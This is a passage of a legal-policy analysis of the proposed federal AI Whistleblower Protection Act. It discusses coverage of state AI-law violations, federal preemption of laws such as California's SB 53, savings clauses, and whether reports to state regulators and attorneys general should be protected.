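A judge might well side with the worker, but the worker would need to know that before sending the report. Until Congress extends the immunity to reports of danger, she could reduce her risk by describing what the model can do and leaving out how the company built it.

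Companies have a legitimate interest in secrecy. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its employees. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. An immunity limited to confidential reports to officials would avoid most of these risks. LawAI suggests that, if companies are still worried, the law could protect only reports to a designated office. That would keep secrets safer, but workers could lose their protection by contacting the wrong agency. It would be better to create the office and let workers choose whether to use it.

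### Breaches of a company's own safety policies

A law could also cover dangerous but lawful conduct by protecting reports that a company has broken its own rules. Luskin (2025), in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, wants the AWPA to cover failures to follow internal safety and security protocols. Her example is employees who told the press in 2024 that OpenAI had rushed its testing of GPT-4 Omni. Workers would find such a rule easier to use than a danger clause, because they could compare the company's conduct with its policy without having to estimate how many people might be hurt.

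However, protection should not depend on a breach of company policy. The experts Governor Newsom convened in California seemed to suggest such a requirement in their draft report, and Bullock and Arnold warned that it would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. It would also allow a company with no safety policy to release a dangerous model and fire anyone who reported it. SB 53's danger clause does not require a breach of policy.

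Luskin's proposal avoids the worst of this problem because a breach of policy would be an additional ground for protection, but it would still give companies some reason to write weaker policies. SB 53 limits that incentive by requiring large frontier developers to have a safety framework. However, the framework has to cover only catastrophic risks, so a company could break its internal rules for testing the hospital agent without breaking its framework.

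## Should federal protection extend to violations of state AI laws?

The AWPA should protect reports about violations of state law, because most of the legal duties that specifically govern AI companies are in state law. As introduced, the bill covers only violations of federal law. Congress could fix this by deleting one word, but some members want to displace many of these state laws. Displacing them would change what workers can report, and careless drafting could weaken the states' own whistleblower protections.

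### Reports the AWPA would miss

Suppose a large frontier developer in California releases a model without running the tests it promised in its published safety framework. The company has broken SB 53, and an engineer reports this to a federal agency. The AWPA would protect her only if her report also qualified on another ground. If the missing tests left a serious danger unaddressed, she could rely on the danger clause. If the company had told customers it ran the tests, she could reasonably believe it had broken the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

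But many state duties are procedural, and a company can breach them without deceiving or endangering anyone. It might report an incident to the state a week late, or change its framework without publishing the new version. Regulators depend on these reports and frameworks to spot dangers early, so they need to know about such failures. An employee who reported such a failure might have no protection under the AWPA.

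Section 1102.5 would protect the engineer in California anyway. SB 53 binds the company wherever its employees work, but a colleague with the same job in Texas could report the same violation and have no clear claim under either state's law. Texas courts let private-sector workers sue over a dismissal mainly when they were fired for refusing to commit a crime, and California's employment laws generally protect people who work in California.

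### The July 2026 proposal

In a July 2026 proposal from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, Gitau and colleagues recommend that the AWPA also cover violations of state law, but only "to the extent that the state law relates to" AI. They argue that state regulation is outpacing federal law and that the gap may widen. Without the change, they say, federal law would protect less than some state laws already do, which would leave workers with fragmented and confusing protections.

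The proposal's aim is right, but its wording needs revision. The AWPA covers violations of any federal law if the violation is connected with AI, whereas the proposal requires the state law itself to relate to AI. That clearly includes SB 53. It also includes parts of some general laws, which is presumably why the proposal uses the phrase "to the extent". For example, Illinois's civil-rights statute has had provisions on employers' use of AI since January 2026, and the phrase would cover only those provisions. It is much less clear whether the proposal covers a company that uses AI to break a state law that never mentions AI.

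The proposal also has some smaller problems:

- **Federal law.** Gitau and colleagues ask for coverage of "any federal law or any state law" that relates to AI, but they attach the AI condition only to the state half. A drafter who copied their sentence into the bill would drop the existing requirement that a federal violation be connected with AI.
- **Rules.** The sentence does not mention state rules and regulations, although their separate proposal to protect workers who refuse illegal orders does. New York's new AI office can write rules, so the omission could matter.
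- **Local law.** New York City requires bias audits of some automated hiring tools. A city ordinance may not count as a "state law".

The proposal names Colorado's SB 24-205 among the laws that make the change necessary, but the state had replaced that act two months earlier. A federal bill should therefore describe the state laws it covers by subject, as the proposal does, rather than list them.

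### Three ways to draft the rule

Congress could keep the bill as it is, add state AI laws, or adopt a state-neutral rule. The last option is the easiest to draft. Deleting the word "Federal" from the definition of an AI violation would extend it to breaches of any law, as long as the breach had the required connection with AI. The table shows how each option would treat some suspected violations.

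| Suspected violation | Federal law only | Federal law and state AI laws | Any law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company falsely advertises that doctors check its medical chatbot's answers | Covered, because federal law bans deceptive advertising | Covered | Covered |
| A company omits a notice about automated decisions that only a state AI law requires | Usually not covered | Covered | Covered |
| A hiring tool illegally rejects older applicants | Covered, because federal law bans age discrimination | Covered | Covered |
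| A hiring tool in California rejects married applicants | Usually not covered | Unclear | Covered |
| A frontier developer breaks the safety framework it published under SB 53 | Covered only if the breach also violates federal law or fits the danger clause | Covered | Covered |

The existing bill covers consumer protection and discrimination relatively well, because general federal statutes already forbid much of what an AI company might do wrong in those areas. Its coverage is weakest on model safety, where Congress has not yet imposed comparable duties.

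The example of the married applicants shows the weakness of the middle option. California's civil-rights statute bans discrimination based on marital status, which the main federal employment laws do not ban. The statute applies to every method of hiring, but since October 2025 state regulations under it have specifically addressed automated decision systems. A lawyer could argue at length over whether the tool broke a law that "relates to" AI, while the employee who noticed the problem probably knows only that the software is rejecting married people.

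The reasonable-belief standard would help her, since a reasonable mistake about how to classify the law should not defeat her claim. But she would still have to decide whether to report without knowing how a judge would rule.

A state-neutral rule avoids that problem, but it could turn many ordinary workplace disputes into federal cases. The bill covers almost every employer and defines AI very broadly. If a hospital's scheduling software denied nurses the meal breaks that state law requires, a nurse fired after complaining to her supervisor could seek double back pay under a law meant for AI insiders. Congress may reasonably want to avoid this.

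The best compromise would be to delete "Federal" and "or committed during", so that the violation has to be *related to* AI. If "or committed during" stayed, even an unrelated breach of a local building code could qualify because of its timing. The nurse would still have a claim, but the bill already gives one to a loan officer who reports that a credit-scoring model breaks federal law, and there seems to be little reason to give the nurse less protection. If Congress finds this too broad, it should cover only state and local laws, rules and regulations that specifically govern AI, and accept that some cases will be wrongly included or excluded.

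### What earlier federal statutes cover

Gitau and colleagues rely on the Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects federal employees who report a violation of "any law, rule, or regulation". They are right that the phrase does not distinguish federal from state law, but they cite a general overview by the Congressional Research Service and no court decision that applies the phrase to a state statute. The surrounding text doesn't settle the matter either. Congress referred to "the laws of any State" in a passage about criminal convictions in the same section. A judge could infer that Congress names state law when it means to include it, or that "any law" is broad enough to include state law without naming it.

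The question rarely arises for federal employees, because states generally cannot regulate federal agencies without Congress's consent. Congress has consented in some areas, such as water pollution, but reports about federal agencies typically concern federal law. The Act is therefore a weak precedent for private companies, which must obey state law.

Two statutes for private-sector workers are better precedents. The law for bank employees covers a possible violation of "any law or regulation". The law for employees of federal contractors covers a violation of "law, rule, or regulation related to a Federal contract". Gitau and colleagues cite the contractor law to argue for protecting outside evaluators. It is also a good model for the AWPA's list of covered violations because it refers to law in general and limits its scope by subject, covering only violations related to a federal contract.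 Many AI companies hold federal contracts, so some of their employees already work under this rule.

Congress has occasionally included state rules explicitly in whistleblower protections. The Safe Drinking Water Act, for example, protects employees who start proceedings to enforce a state's drinking-water regulations. This shows that Congress can give a worker a federal claim for helping to enforce a state rule. The parallel is imperfect, however, because states run their drinking-water programs under federal minimum standards, and AI has no such arrangement.

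Other statutes support the narrower approach. The closed list in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act contains only federal laws and rules, although states also have securities laws. The railroad whistleblower law covers violations of "any Federal law, rule, or regulation" on railroad safety or security. However, federal law displaces most state rules on railroad safety, so Congress left out very little by covering only federal violations. An AI whistleblower law limited to federal violations would leave out most of the relevant rules.

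The trucking law protects a driver who files a complaint about a violation of a vehicle safety "regulation, standard, or order", without specifying which government's. But when a driver refuses to drive because of a violation, the regulation must be one "of the United States". The difference suggests that a complaint about a state safety rule can qualify.

There is therefore some precedent for covering violations of state law, but Congress has not done so routinely. It has tended to limit protection to federal law when most of the rules were federal.

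### Objections to covering state law

One objection to the amendment is that a federal right should not depend on which state's laws a company has to follow. An employee would be protected for reporting a missing safety framework at a company subject to SB 53, but not at a company that did business only in states with no such law. That difference would come from the companies' duties, not from the workers' rights. Within a company, the amendment would make protection more even, since an engineer in Texas would have the same claim as her colleague in California.

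Extending federal protection to violations of state AI laws would also require Labor Department investigators to sometimes interpret New York's or Illinois's AI statute, perhaps before any court in that state had done so. They would need to decide only whether the worker's reading was reasonable, and their decision would not bind the state. The same investigators already handle complaints about securities, aviation, nuclear power and food, though other agencies write those rules. Federal judges also routinely interpret state law in disputes between citizens of different states.

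Gitau and colleagues concede that the amendment "adds doctrinal complications" but do not explain them. One is probably that Congress would be protecting reports about laws that states have not yet written. That is not a serious obstacle, because in *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958) the Supreme Court upheld a statute that applies a state's criminal law on federal land inside the state, including offenses that the state creates later. If Congress can adopt future state law for criminal prosecutions, it can presumably do the same to protect whistleblowers from being fired.

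The objection that states already provide remedies is more persuasive. Bloomberg Government notes that many state anti-retaliation laws let workers recover economic damages and legal costs, and some allow damages for emotional distress or punitive damages. New York's general whistleblower law is in some ways stronger than the AWPA. An employee in New York or California who reports a violation of that state's AI law usually already has a claim under state law.

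But the state laws have gaps that the AWPA would fill. California's laws do not cover independent contractors. States also cannot reliably keep whistleblower disputes out of private arbitration, because the Supreme Court held in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that prohibit arbitration of a particular type of claim. Congress can make exceptions to that Act, and the AWPA would make one for claims brought under it. A worker who had signed an arbitration agreement could therefore take her federal claim to court even if her state claim had to go to an arbitrator.

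The political objection is the hardest to answer. Obernolte, the lead sponsor of the AWPA in the House, also leads the effort to preempt state AI laws. He and other Republicans may not want to vote for a bill that gives workers a federal remedy for reporting violations of those laws. Supporters of the AWPA have already linked the two issues in a December 2025 coalition letter that backed the bill and opposed federal preemption.

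Some evidence suggests that the amendment would not prevent the bill from passing. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, thinks preemption itself will need support from both parties. However, a senator can oppose a ban on state laws without wanting the Labor Department to handle complaints about them.

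Supporters could also point out that the amendment would not endorse any state law or stop Congress from overriding one later. If that argument failed and the amendment put the whole bill at risk, Congress should pass the AWPA without the amendment. The bill's danger clause and its coverage of contractors would still help workers in every state, and California, New York and Illinois already protect most employees who report violations of their AI laws.

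### The campaign to displace state AI laws

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also expressly forbid states to regulate a subject. A president cannot override state laws alone, and a federal agency can do so only with authority from Congress.

President Trump's main attempt so far to limit state AI laws has been Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant program. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In March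 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would displace a state law such as Colorado's AI Act by implication, wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement would not bind a court, but it might encourage companies to challenge state laws.

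None of this has changed what workers can report in California, New York or Illinois. A state AI law stays in force until a court blocks it, Congress displaces it or the state repeals it. But federal pressure can lead a state to weaken its own law without a court ruling, which leaves employees fewer violations to report. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the state rewrote the act before any court had decided. EPIC complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements.

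### The bills in Congress

A statute could go much further in displacing state AI laws. The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would have stopped states from establishing, continuing or enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The following month, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-safety part of the package as a separate bill, the U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would displace a narrower set of state laws, but permanently.

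| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models | "New substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Duration | Three years | No time limit |
| State laws spared | General laws, common-law remedies, and laws on the use or deployment of AI | General laws that do not target AI developers, and laws on AI users and deployers, the protection of minors, and government purchasing |
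| Federal whistleblower section | Yes, for violations of federal law | None |

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the June draft could preempt all three states' frontier AI laws. The Future of Privacy Forum also expected the draft to affect these laws most, and warned that many other state laws mix rules on development with rules on deployment. For example, a law about how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but one requiring changes to a chatbot's training might not.

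The FRONTIER Act is ambiguous in a different way, because it bars "new" obligations. That could mean duties that federal law does not already impose, or only duties that a state adopts after the bill passes. On the second reading, SB 53 would survive. The sponsors did not intend that result, since the summary from Trahan's office lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. If the bill passed, California could still argue that Congress had enacted the text and not the summary.

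Either bill would replace many of the lost state duties with federal ones, so an employee could often report the same conduct as a violation of federal law. But the federal duties would differ in places. New York will give companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while the June draft would give them 15 days in most cases. If a company waited ten days, its employees would have a violation to report under New York's law but not under the draft. But the draft would require companies to report a theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt, which SB 53 does not.

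Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged it harmful overall because of its sweeping preemption (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). The FRONTIER Act narrows the preemption but omits the draft's whistleblower section. If Congress passed it without the AWPA, employees in California, New York and Illinois could rely on their states' general whistleblower laws, which cover violations of federal law. The engineer in Texas might have a new federal violation to report but still no protection for reporting it.

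### The position in late 2026

No statute had preempted state AI laws by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. Like the AWPA, the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by January 3, 2027.

Democrats will control the House in the new Congress, and the bill is changing accordingly. On November 19, Trahan published a summary that called for "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast. The federal bill would preempt only state laws that protect the public less than it does. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard.

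A floor would be much better for whistleblowers than a ban, because stricter state duties would remain and employees could keep reporting breaches of them. But a court or agency would have to decide which laws are "more protective". New York's 72-hour deadline is plainly stricter than a 15-day one, but a state law that applies to more companies and demands less of each is harder to rank. Until that decision, an employee could not be sure that the rule whose violation she wanted to report was still in force.

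### Would SB 53's whistleblower sections survive?

SB 53 contains both AI regulation and employment law. Its transparency rules specify what developers must publish and report, while its whistleblower sections, which are in the Labor Code, restrict how developers can treat their employees. The transparency rules are an obvious target for preemption, but the whistleblower sections could probably survive, though neither federal bill expressly preserves them.

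Under the June draft, California could argue that a ban on retaliation regulates employment, not the development of AI models. A company would reply that the sections apply only to frontier developers and mainly concern dangers from their models. California has the better argument, because an engineer builds a model the same way whether or not her employer can legally fire her for reporting.

The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *English v. General Electric* (1990). Vera English, a laboratory technician at a nuclear fuel plant, reported safety violations, lost her job, and sued under state law for emotional distress. The company argued that federal law controls nuclear safety and already had its own whistleblower provision. The Court unanimously allowed her claim to proceed because its effect on decisions about nuclear safety was too indirect for federal law to preempt it.

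That case did not involve an express ban on state laws, but such bans have blocked whistleblower claims before. Congress has barred states from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline. The clause does not mention employment, but in *Botz v. Omni Air International* (2002), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for seven Midwestern and Southern states, held that it blocked a flight attendant's claim under Minnesota's whistleblower law. Other appeals courts disagreed, and the Eighth Circuit reversed itself in *Watson v. Air Methods* (2017). Airline workers in those states had less protection during the fifteen years between the two rulings.

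The wording of the FRONTIER Act is safer in this respect. Its clause covers disclosures *by a developer*, assessments by outsiders, and incident reports *by a developer*. When an employee warns the attorney general, the developer is not making the disclosure, so SB 53's bans on retaliation and on contracts that block reports should fall outside the clause.

The anonymous internal channel is more exposed to preemption. Large developers must give whistleblowers who use it monthly updates on the company's response. The U.S. Congress text covers disclosures to the public, to a state or to any "other person" about how a developer manages catastrophic risks. A company could argue that this includes the monthly updates, so California can no longer require them. The wording allows that reading, though a court might find it far-fetched because the clause seems to be about public transparency.

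Neither federal bill is likely to preempt Section 1102.5 or the general laws of New York and Illinois, because both bills exempt laws of general applicability and these state laws cover every industry. This is a practical advantage of protecting AI workers through a general statute.

### Reports about a displaced law

Preemption could leave workers with less to report even if every whistleblower section survived. If Congress displaced SB 53's transparency rules, covered employees could still report catastrophic dangers but almost no violations. Section 1102.5 would also cover fewer violations, because a company can't violate a duty that the state can no longer impose.

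Protection would depend partly on the timing of the report. Suppose an engineer reports in March that her company has ignored its SB 53 framework, and Congress preempts the framework rules in June. Her report should stay protected even if the company fires her in July, because the conduct was a violation when it happened and she had reasonable cause to think so.

If the company ignores its framework in August and the engineer reports it then, her position is weaker. A court would ask whether she could reasonably believe that the rule was still in force. A safety researcher who had read that Congress was limiting state AI laws, but not which parts of SB 53 were affected, would have a fair argument, while a company lawyer who had advised on the change would not. If the company had also broken the equivalent federal rule, the engineer could rely on that violation instead.

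Uncertainty about the scope of preemption would help workers in court, because more of their mistakes would count as reasonable. But it would also discourage reporting, since few people will risk their careers on a guess about whether a rule concerns development or deployment.

The bar in the June draft would last three years. In the 19th century, the Supreme Court held that a federal bankruptcy law only suspended state insolvency laws, and that the state laws revived when Congress repealed the federal one. SB 53 could similarly revive if Congress let the bar expire. An employee could then report new violations, but the company's conduct during the three years would still not violate state law.

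### What a savings clause should say

A savings clause lists the state laws that a federal statute leaves alone. The clauses in the two bills protect general laws, so they would save Section 1102.5 but might not save a whistleblower law written for AI. A better clause would do three things:

1. Preserve any state law that bans retaliation, restricts contracts that block reports, or requires notices and internal reporting channels, *including a law that applies only to AI developers*.
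2. Protect a worker who reports a violation of a state requirement that she reasonably believes is in force, even if a court later finds that federal law has displaced it.
3. Apply to federal regulations as well as to the statute, so that an agency could not undo the protection by writing a rule.

The second item is the most unusual and probably the most useful. It would let Congress decide which AI rules states can enforce without putting employees at risk if they misjudge which rules still apply. It would also burden companies very little, since they would not have to obey a displaced rule, only refrain from punishing someone who thought they had to.

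The AWPA also needs a savings clause, because it has no provision on state law. *English* suggests that workers could still use their state claims alongside the federal one, but Congress has usually settled this in the statute. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act states that its whistleblower section does not diminish an employee's rights under any federal or state law, and the railroad and trucking laws have similar provisions. Congress could copy the Sarbanes-Oxley sentence into the AWPA and extend it to contractors.

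## Should state regulators and attorneys general be protected recipients?

The AWPA should protect reports to state regulators and attorneys general, because they enforce most of the laws written specifically for AI. The bill may already do this, but its wording is ambiguous, and a worker who guesses wrong could lose her job with no federal remedy. Concerns about secrecy and expertise are a good reason to build a well-equipped central office, but they don't justify letting a company fire someone for reporting to a state office.

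### How to read the AWPA's list

The bill protects reports to "the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General". This almost certainly means the U.S. attorney general, because Congress normally writes "the attorney general of a State" when it means a state official. The Consumer Product Safety Act, for example, requires people who sue under it to notify "the Attorney General", but protects whistleblower reports to "the attorney general of a State". A worker could easily misread the bill, because "the Attorney General" in SB 53 means California's.

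A state attorney general's office could still qualify under the bill's next item, "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", since much of its job is enforcing the law. The dispute would be over whether that item includes state agencies.

The worker's side has the better argument. A state agency is an agency in ordinary English, and the U.S. Senate text has no definition that excludes it. Sarbanes-Oxley, whose wording the bill follows closely, protects reports to "a Federal regulatory or law enforcement agency", and the AWPA repeats the phrase without "Federal". Grassley, the AWPA's lead sponsor, presumably knew the difference, since Gitau and colleagues say he helped write the original Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower section. The bill also uses "Federal" to limit which laws count, so its drafters could have limited the agencies in the same way. A state health department is also an obvious place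 to report a danger to public health.

A company would answer that the item is listed between the U.S. attorney general and Congress, in a bill about violations of federal law. It could add that Congress usually mentions state agencies when it wants to include them, as it did when protecting railroad workers. The omission of "Federal" might even be a mistake, because the bill also omits Sarbanes-Oxley's sentence on burdens of proof in court, apparently by accident.

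Gitau and colleagues seem to doubt the broad reading, since they want Congress to add state regulators and attorneys general to the list of protected recipients. They present this as a consequence of covering violations of state law and don't argue for it separately. The request carries a small risk, because if Congress voted the amendment down and then passed the bill, companies would cite the vote as evidence that the list excludes state offices. Sponsors could reduce the risk by calling the change a clarification.

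### What a worker's lawyer could advise

If the AWPA passed unchanged, a lawyer could not promise the engineer with the biological-weapons memo that the Act would protect her if she sent it to her state's attorney general. The reasonable-belief standard would help if she was wrong about the danger, but probably not if she wrongly believed that the attorney general was a protected recipient. The bill applies that standard to the conduct she reports and to a colleague's authority to deal with it, but not to recipients outside the company.

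Her safest course would be to send the memo first to a federal agency, such as the FBI, and keep proof of the date. She could then send the state attorney general a copy that mentions the federal report. The mention matters because she would have to show that the company knew about a *protected* report. If managers saw only a state copy that didn't mention the FBI, the company could say it fired her over an unprotected letter and knew of no other.

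State law would often make this precaution unnecessary. New York's section 740 covers reports to state agencies, and so does California's Section 1102.5 if the engineer suspects a violation. The uncertainty therefore mainly affects people with no state claim, such as an independent contractor in California or an engineer in Texas.

### Recipient lists in other federal statutes

Congress has no standard list of protected recipients. Outside the company, Sarbanes-Oxley covers only federal bodies. The *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (CPSIA)* adds a state's attorney general, as do the food-safety provision, *Employee protections* in the U.S. Code, and the health-insurance provision, *§1558 of the Affordable Care Act (ACA), P.L. 111-148*. The *Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 (CFPA)* and the *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)* have even wider lists.

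| Subject of the law | Covered violations | Government recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud (Sarbanes-Oxley) | Listed federal fraud laws and SEC rules | Federal regulatory and law enforcement agencies, Congress |
| Consumer products | Laws that the Consumer Product Safety Commission enforces | The federal government, a state's attorney general |
| Food safety | The federal food and drug statute | The federal government, a state's attorney general |
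| Health insurance | The Affordable Care Act's insurance rules | The federal government, a state's attorney general |
| Consumer finance | Laws within the jurisdiction of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | The Bureau, and any other federal, state or local authority or law enforcement agency |
| Rail safety | Federal law on rail safety or security, and gross misuse of public money for it | Federal, state and local regulatory and law enforcement agencies, Congress, the Government Accountability Office |

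Five of these six laws protect reports to state officials, although the violations they cover are almost entirely federal. The law for bank employees covers a possible violation of any law or regulation, but protects reports only to federal banking agencies and the U.S. attorney general. Congress can therefore choose the protected recipients independently of the covered violations.

This gives the AWPA's sponsors some room to bargain. A member of Congress who wants to displace state AI laws might refuse to cover violations of those laws but still let workers tell state officials about federal violations and serious dangers. The opposite combination, covering breaches of SB 53 but protecting only reports to federal bodies, would make little sense for AI, because an engineer could safely report a breach only to offices that can't enforce SB 53.

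Congress had a practical reason to protect employees who report product-safety violations to state attorneys general. The *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008*, which created the whistleblower protection, also let attorneys general sue in federal court to stop violations that affect their residents. For example, an attorney general who learns from an employee that a company sells medicine without the required child-resistant packaging can seek an injunction.

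But listing only attorneys general would leave gaps. The food-safety law does not mention state health and agriculture departments, even though they inspect many food plants. An AI law with the same wording would omit the office in New York's Department of Financial Services that will receive companies' incident reports, and the emergency agencies that receive them in California and Illinois.

The rail law's phrase, "a Federal, State, or local regulatory or law enforcement agency", would cover New York's office. It might not cover California's Office of Emergency Services, which collects reports under SB 53 but does not enforce that law. The consumer-finance law is the better model for the AWPA because it avoids this problem by protecting reports to any "government authority".

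The rail law's danger clause lists no recipients, so a railroad worker who spots a cracked rail doesn't have to work out which office to tell. The AWPA would apply the same list of recipients to dangers as to violations.

### Digital Realty and the cost of a narrow list

A whistleblower's protection can depend on reporting to one particular recipient, as it did in *Digital Realty* (2018). Paul Somers lost that case because the Dodd-Frank Act defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information about a securities violation "to the Commission", meaning the SEC, and he had told only his senior managers. Sarbanes-Oxley would have covered his report, but he had missed its deadline for complaints.

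The SEC had issued a regulation that extended Dodd-Frank's protection to people who reported only inside their companies, and the trial court deferred to it, according to Ballotpedia's *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*. Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the regulation was valid. The Supreme Court found the statutory definition "unambiguous," as quoted in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision* (2018), so the SEC could not widen it.

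The same would be true of an AI law that clearly listed only federal recipients. The Labor Department could not add state offices by regulation, even if it thought Congress had left them out by mistake. An ambiguous list would give the department a stronger argument for including them, but since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

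First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers (2018)* takes the case as a sign that the Court will read whistleblower laws strictly according to their definitions. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't settle how to read the AWPA, because Dodd-Frank had an explicit definition that mentioned one agency, whereas the AWPA leaves "agency" undefined. A strict reading of the AWPA might even favor the worker, since a judge would have to add the word "Federal" to exclude a state agency.

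Narrow lists of protected recipients can also hurt employers. After *Digital Realty*, an employee who wanted Dodd-Frank's protection had good reason to contact the SEC before telling her supervisor. A company that would rather hear about a dangerous model from its own staff than from a regulator should want the law to protect internal reports as well as external ones.

### Beri and Baker's study of 30 whistleblowers

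There is little data on where whistleblowers take their concerns. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, and 73% occurred in the United States. Beri spent about 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields on topics such as the whistleblower's job, motives and treatment. The study gives a range where the sources were unclear.

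| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| First report went outside the organization | 50% |
| Final report went outside the organization | At least 83% |
| Whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Whistleblower was unjustly fired | 20–30% |
| Whistleblowing harmed the person's career | 43–57% |
| Doubt that anyone would act discouraged the person | 40–83% |
| Whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |

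The shift from internal to external reports is the most relevant result. Many whistleblowers try a manager first, get no result, and then go to someone more independent. A law that protects reports at only one stage will leave many of them unprotected at another.

The figures need caution, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, because their sample contains only people who eventually succeeded in drawing attention to wrongdoing, and it overrepresents famous cases. The bias toward famous cases probably explains the low share who sought anonymity, because a case is less likely to become famous if nobody knows who the whistleblower was. It may also inflate the share of final reports that went outside the company, since a complaint that stays inside seldom makes the news. However, Beri and Baker point out that an earlier study without this bias found the same movement toward external recipients.

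The sample is also small. Even if it were random, 15 out of 30 would be consistent with a true share from about 33% to 67%. And "external" includes journalists and WikiLeaks as well as government agencies, so the study cannot show whether whistleblowers prefer state offices to federal ones. It supports protecting several kinds of recipients, but it doesn't show which government offices they should include.

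One of the study's recommendations conflicts with its own data. Beri and Baker propose a ban on retaliation "as in Dodd-Frank Section 922", which did not protect Somers, who had reported only internally. Half of the whistleblowers in the sample, 15 people, first reported internally, and a law copied from section 922 would have left them unprotected at that stage. Congress should copy the ban from Sarbanes-Oxley, which covers internal reports, and widen the list of government recipients.

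### Why workers need state offices

A state office can often act on a report when a federal one cannot. If someone reports that a large frontier developer ignored its published safety framework, California's attorney general can seek a fine. A federal agency that received the same report would have to find a violation of federal law or pass the report on. The good-practice guide *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends protecting reports to relevant state and federal agencies, and says that having an agency with the power to act on a report is as important as the protection itself.

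State offices also give workers an alternative when the federal government is unwilling to act. An engineer who discovered a breach of a state AI law might reasonably doubt that the Justice Department would welcome a report, since it has a task force for challenging such laws. A state attorney general may likewise be reluctant to pursue a large local employer, so protecting reports to both state and federal offices gives workers another option in either case.

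The two levels of government may also want the same report for different reasons, so the engineer shouldn't have to choose which one to tell. If her company misled the public about the biological-weapons tests, the FBI might want to know who could misuse the model, while California's attorney general would want to know whether the company's statement broke SB 53.

Congress could change this balance by moving enforcement to the federal government. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A federal office that could stop a release would be the best recipient for the engineer's memo. State offices would have fewer AI laws to enforce, which would weaken the case for including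 them. Some case would remain, because they would probably still enforce general fraud and consumer protection laws, and state police would still investigate crimes.

### Secrecy, expertise and scattered reports

Companies reasonably worry about how many offices might hold their secrets. A report about a dangerous model could contain test results, security details or instructions that would help someone misuse the model. The fifty states have many agencies, and some would store such a report badly. Companies could also fear that a state's public-records law would force an agency to release the report, and a federal whistleblower law would not by itself create an exemption like the one in SB 53.

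However, Congress has already accepted some of this risk by granting trade-secret immunity for some confidential reports to state and local officials. A worker can also often make a useful first report without disclosing the most sensitive material. The engineer could tell a state attorney general that tests had revealed a biological-weapons risk and offer to provide the details securely.

National security is a better reason for caution. If a foreign government is trying to steal a model's weights, the FBI can investigate, but few state offices have the staff or clearances to help. Telling more people could also alert the thief. But the AWPA protects only lawful acts, so it would not cover someone who gave classified information to a state official not authorized to receive it. For most other reports, Congress can steer workers toward the right office without removing protection from those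 who choose another.

Few state offices are likely to have much technical expertise. Ganz and Koch say that any agency that receives AI reports needs staff who can evaluate them, or ready access to such people, and they apply this to attorneys general, California's Office of Emergency Services and federal regulators. Without that expertise, an official may ignore a serious test result or waste months on a harmless one. Federal agencies can make the same mistake, and the AWPA would protect reports to any federal regulator, including many that know nothing about AI. Excluding state agencies therefore would not limit the bill's list to expert offices.

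A stronger objection to protecting reports to state officials is that related reports could end up scattered across offices. Suppose three employees of one company each notice a different weakness in its security. One writes to California's attorney general, another to New York's new office, and the third to the FBI. Each report might look minor on its own, but together they would show that an outsider could copy the company's most advanced model. If the law protected reports to fewer offices, one office would be more likely to see all three.

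But a short list of recipients works only if workers know about it and trust the offices on it. Otherwise, some will stay silent, and others will report to an office that isn't on it and lose their protection. Agencies can share the reports they receive, but that doesn't help when a worker is too afraid to report.

### A central office with a duty to refer

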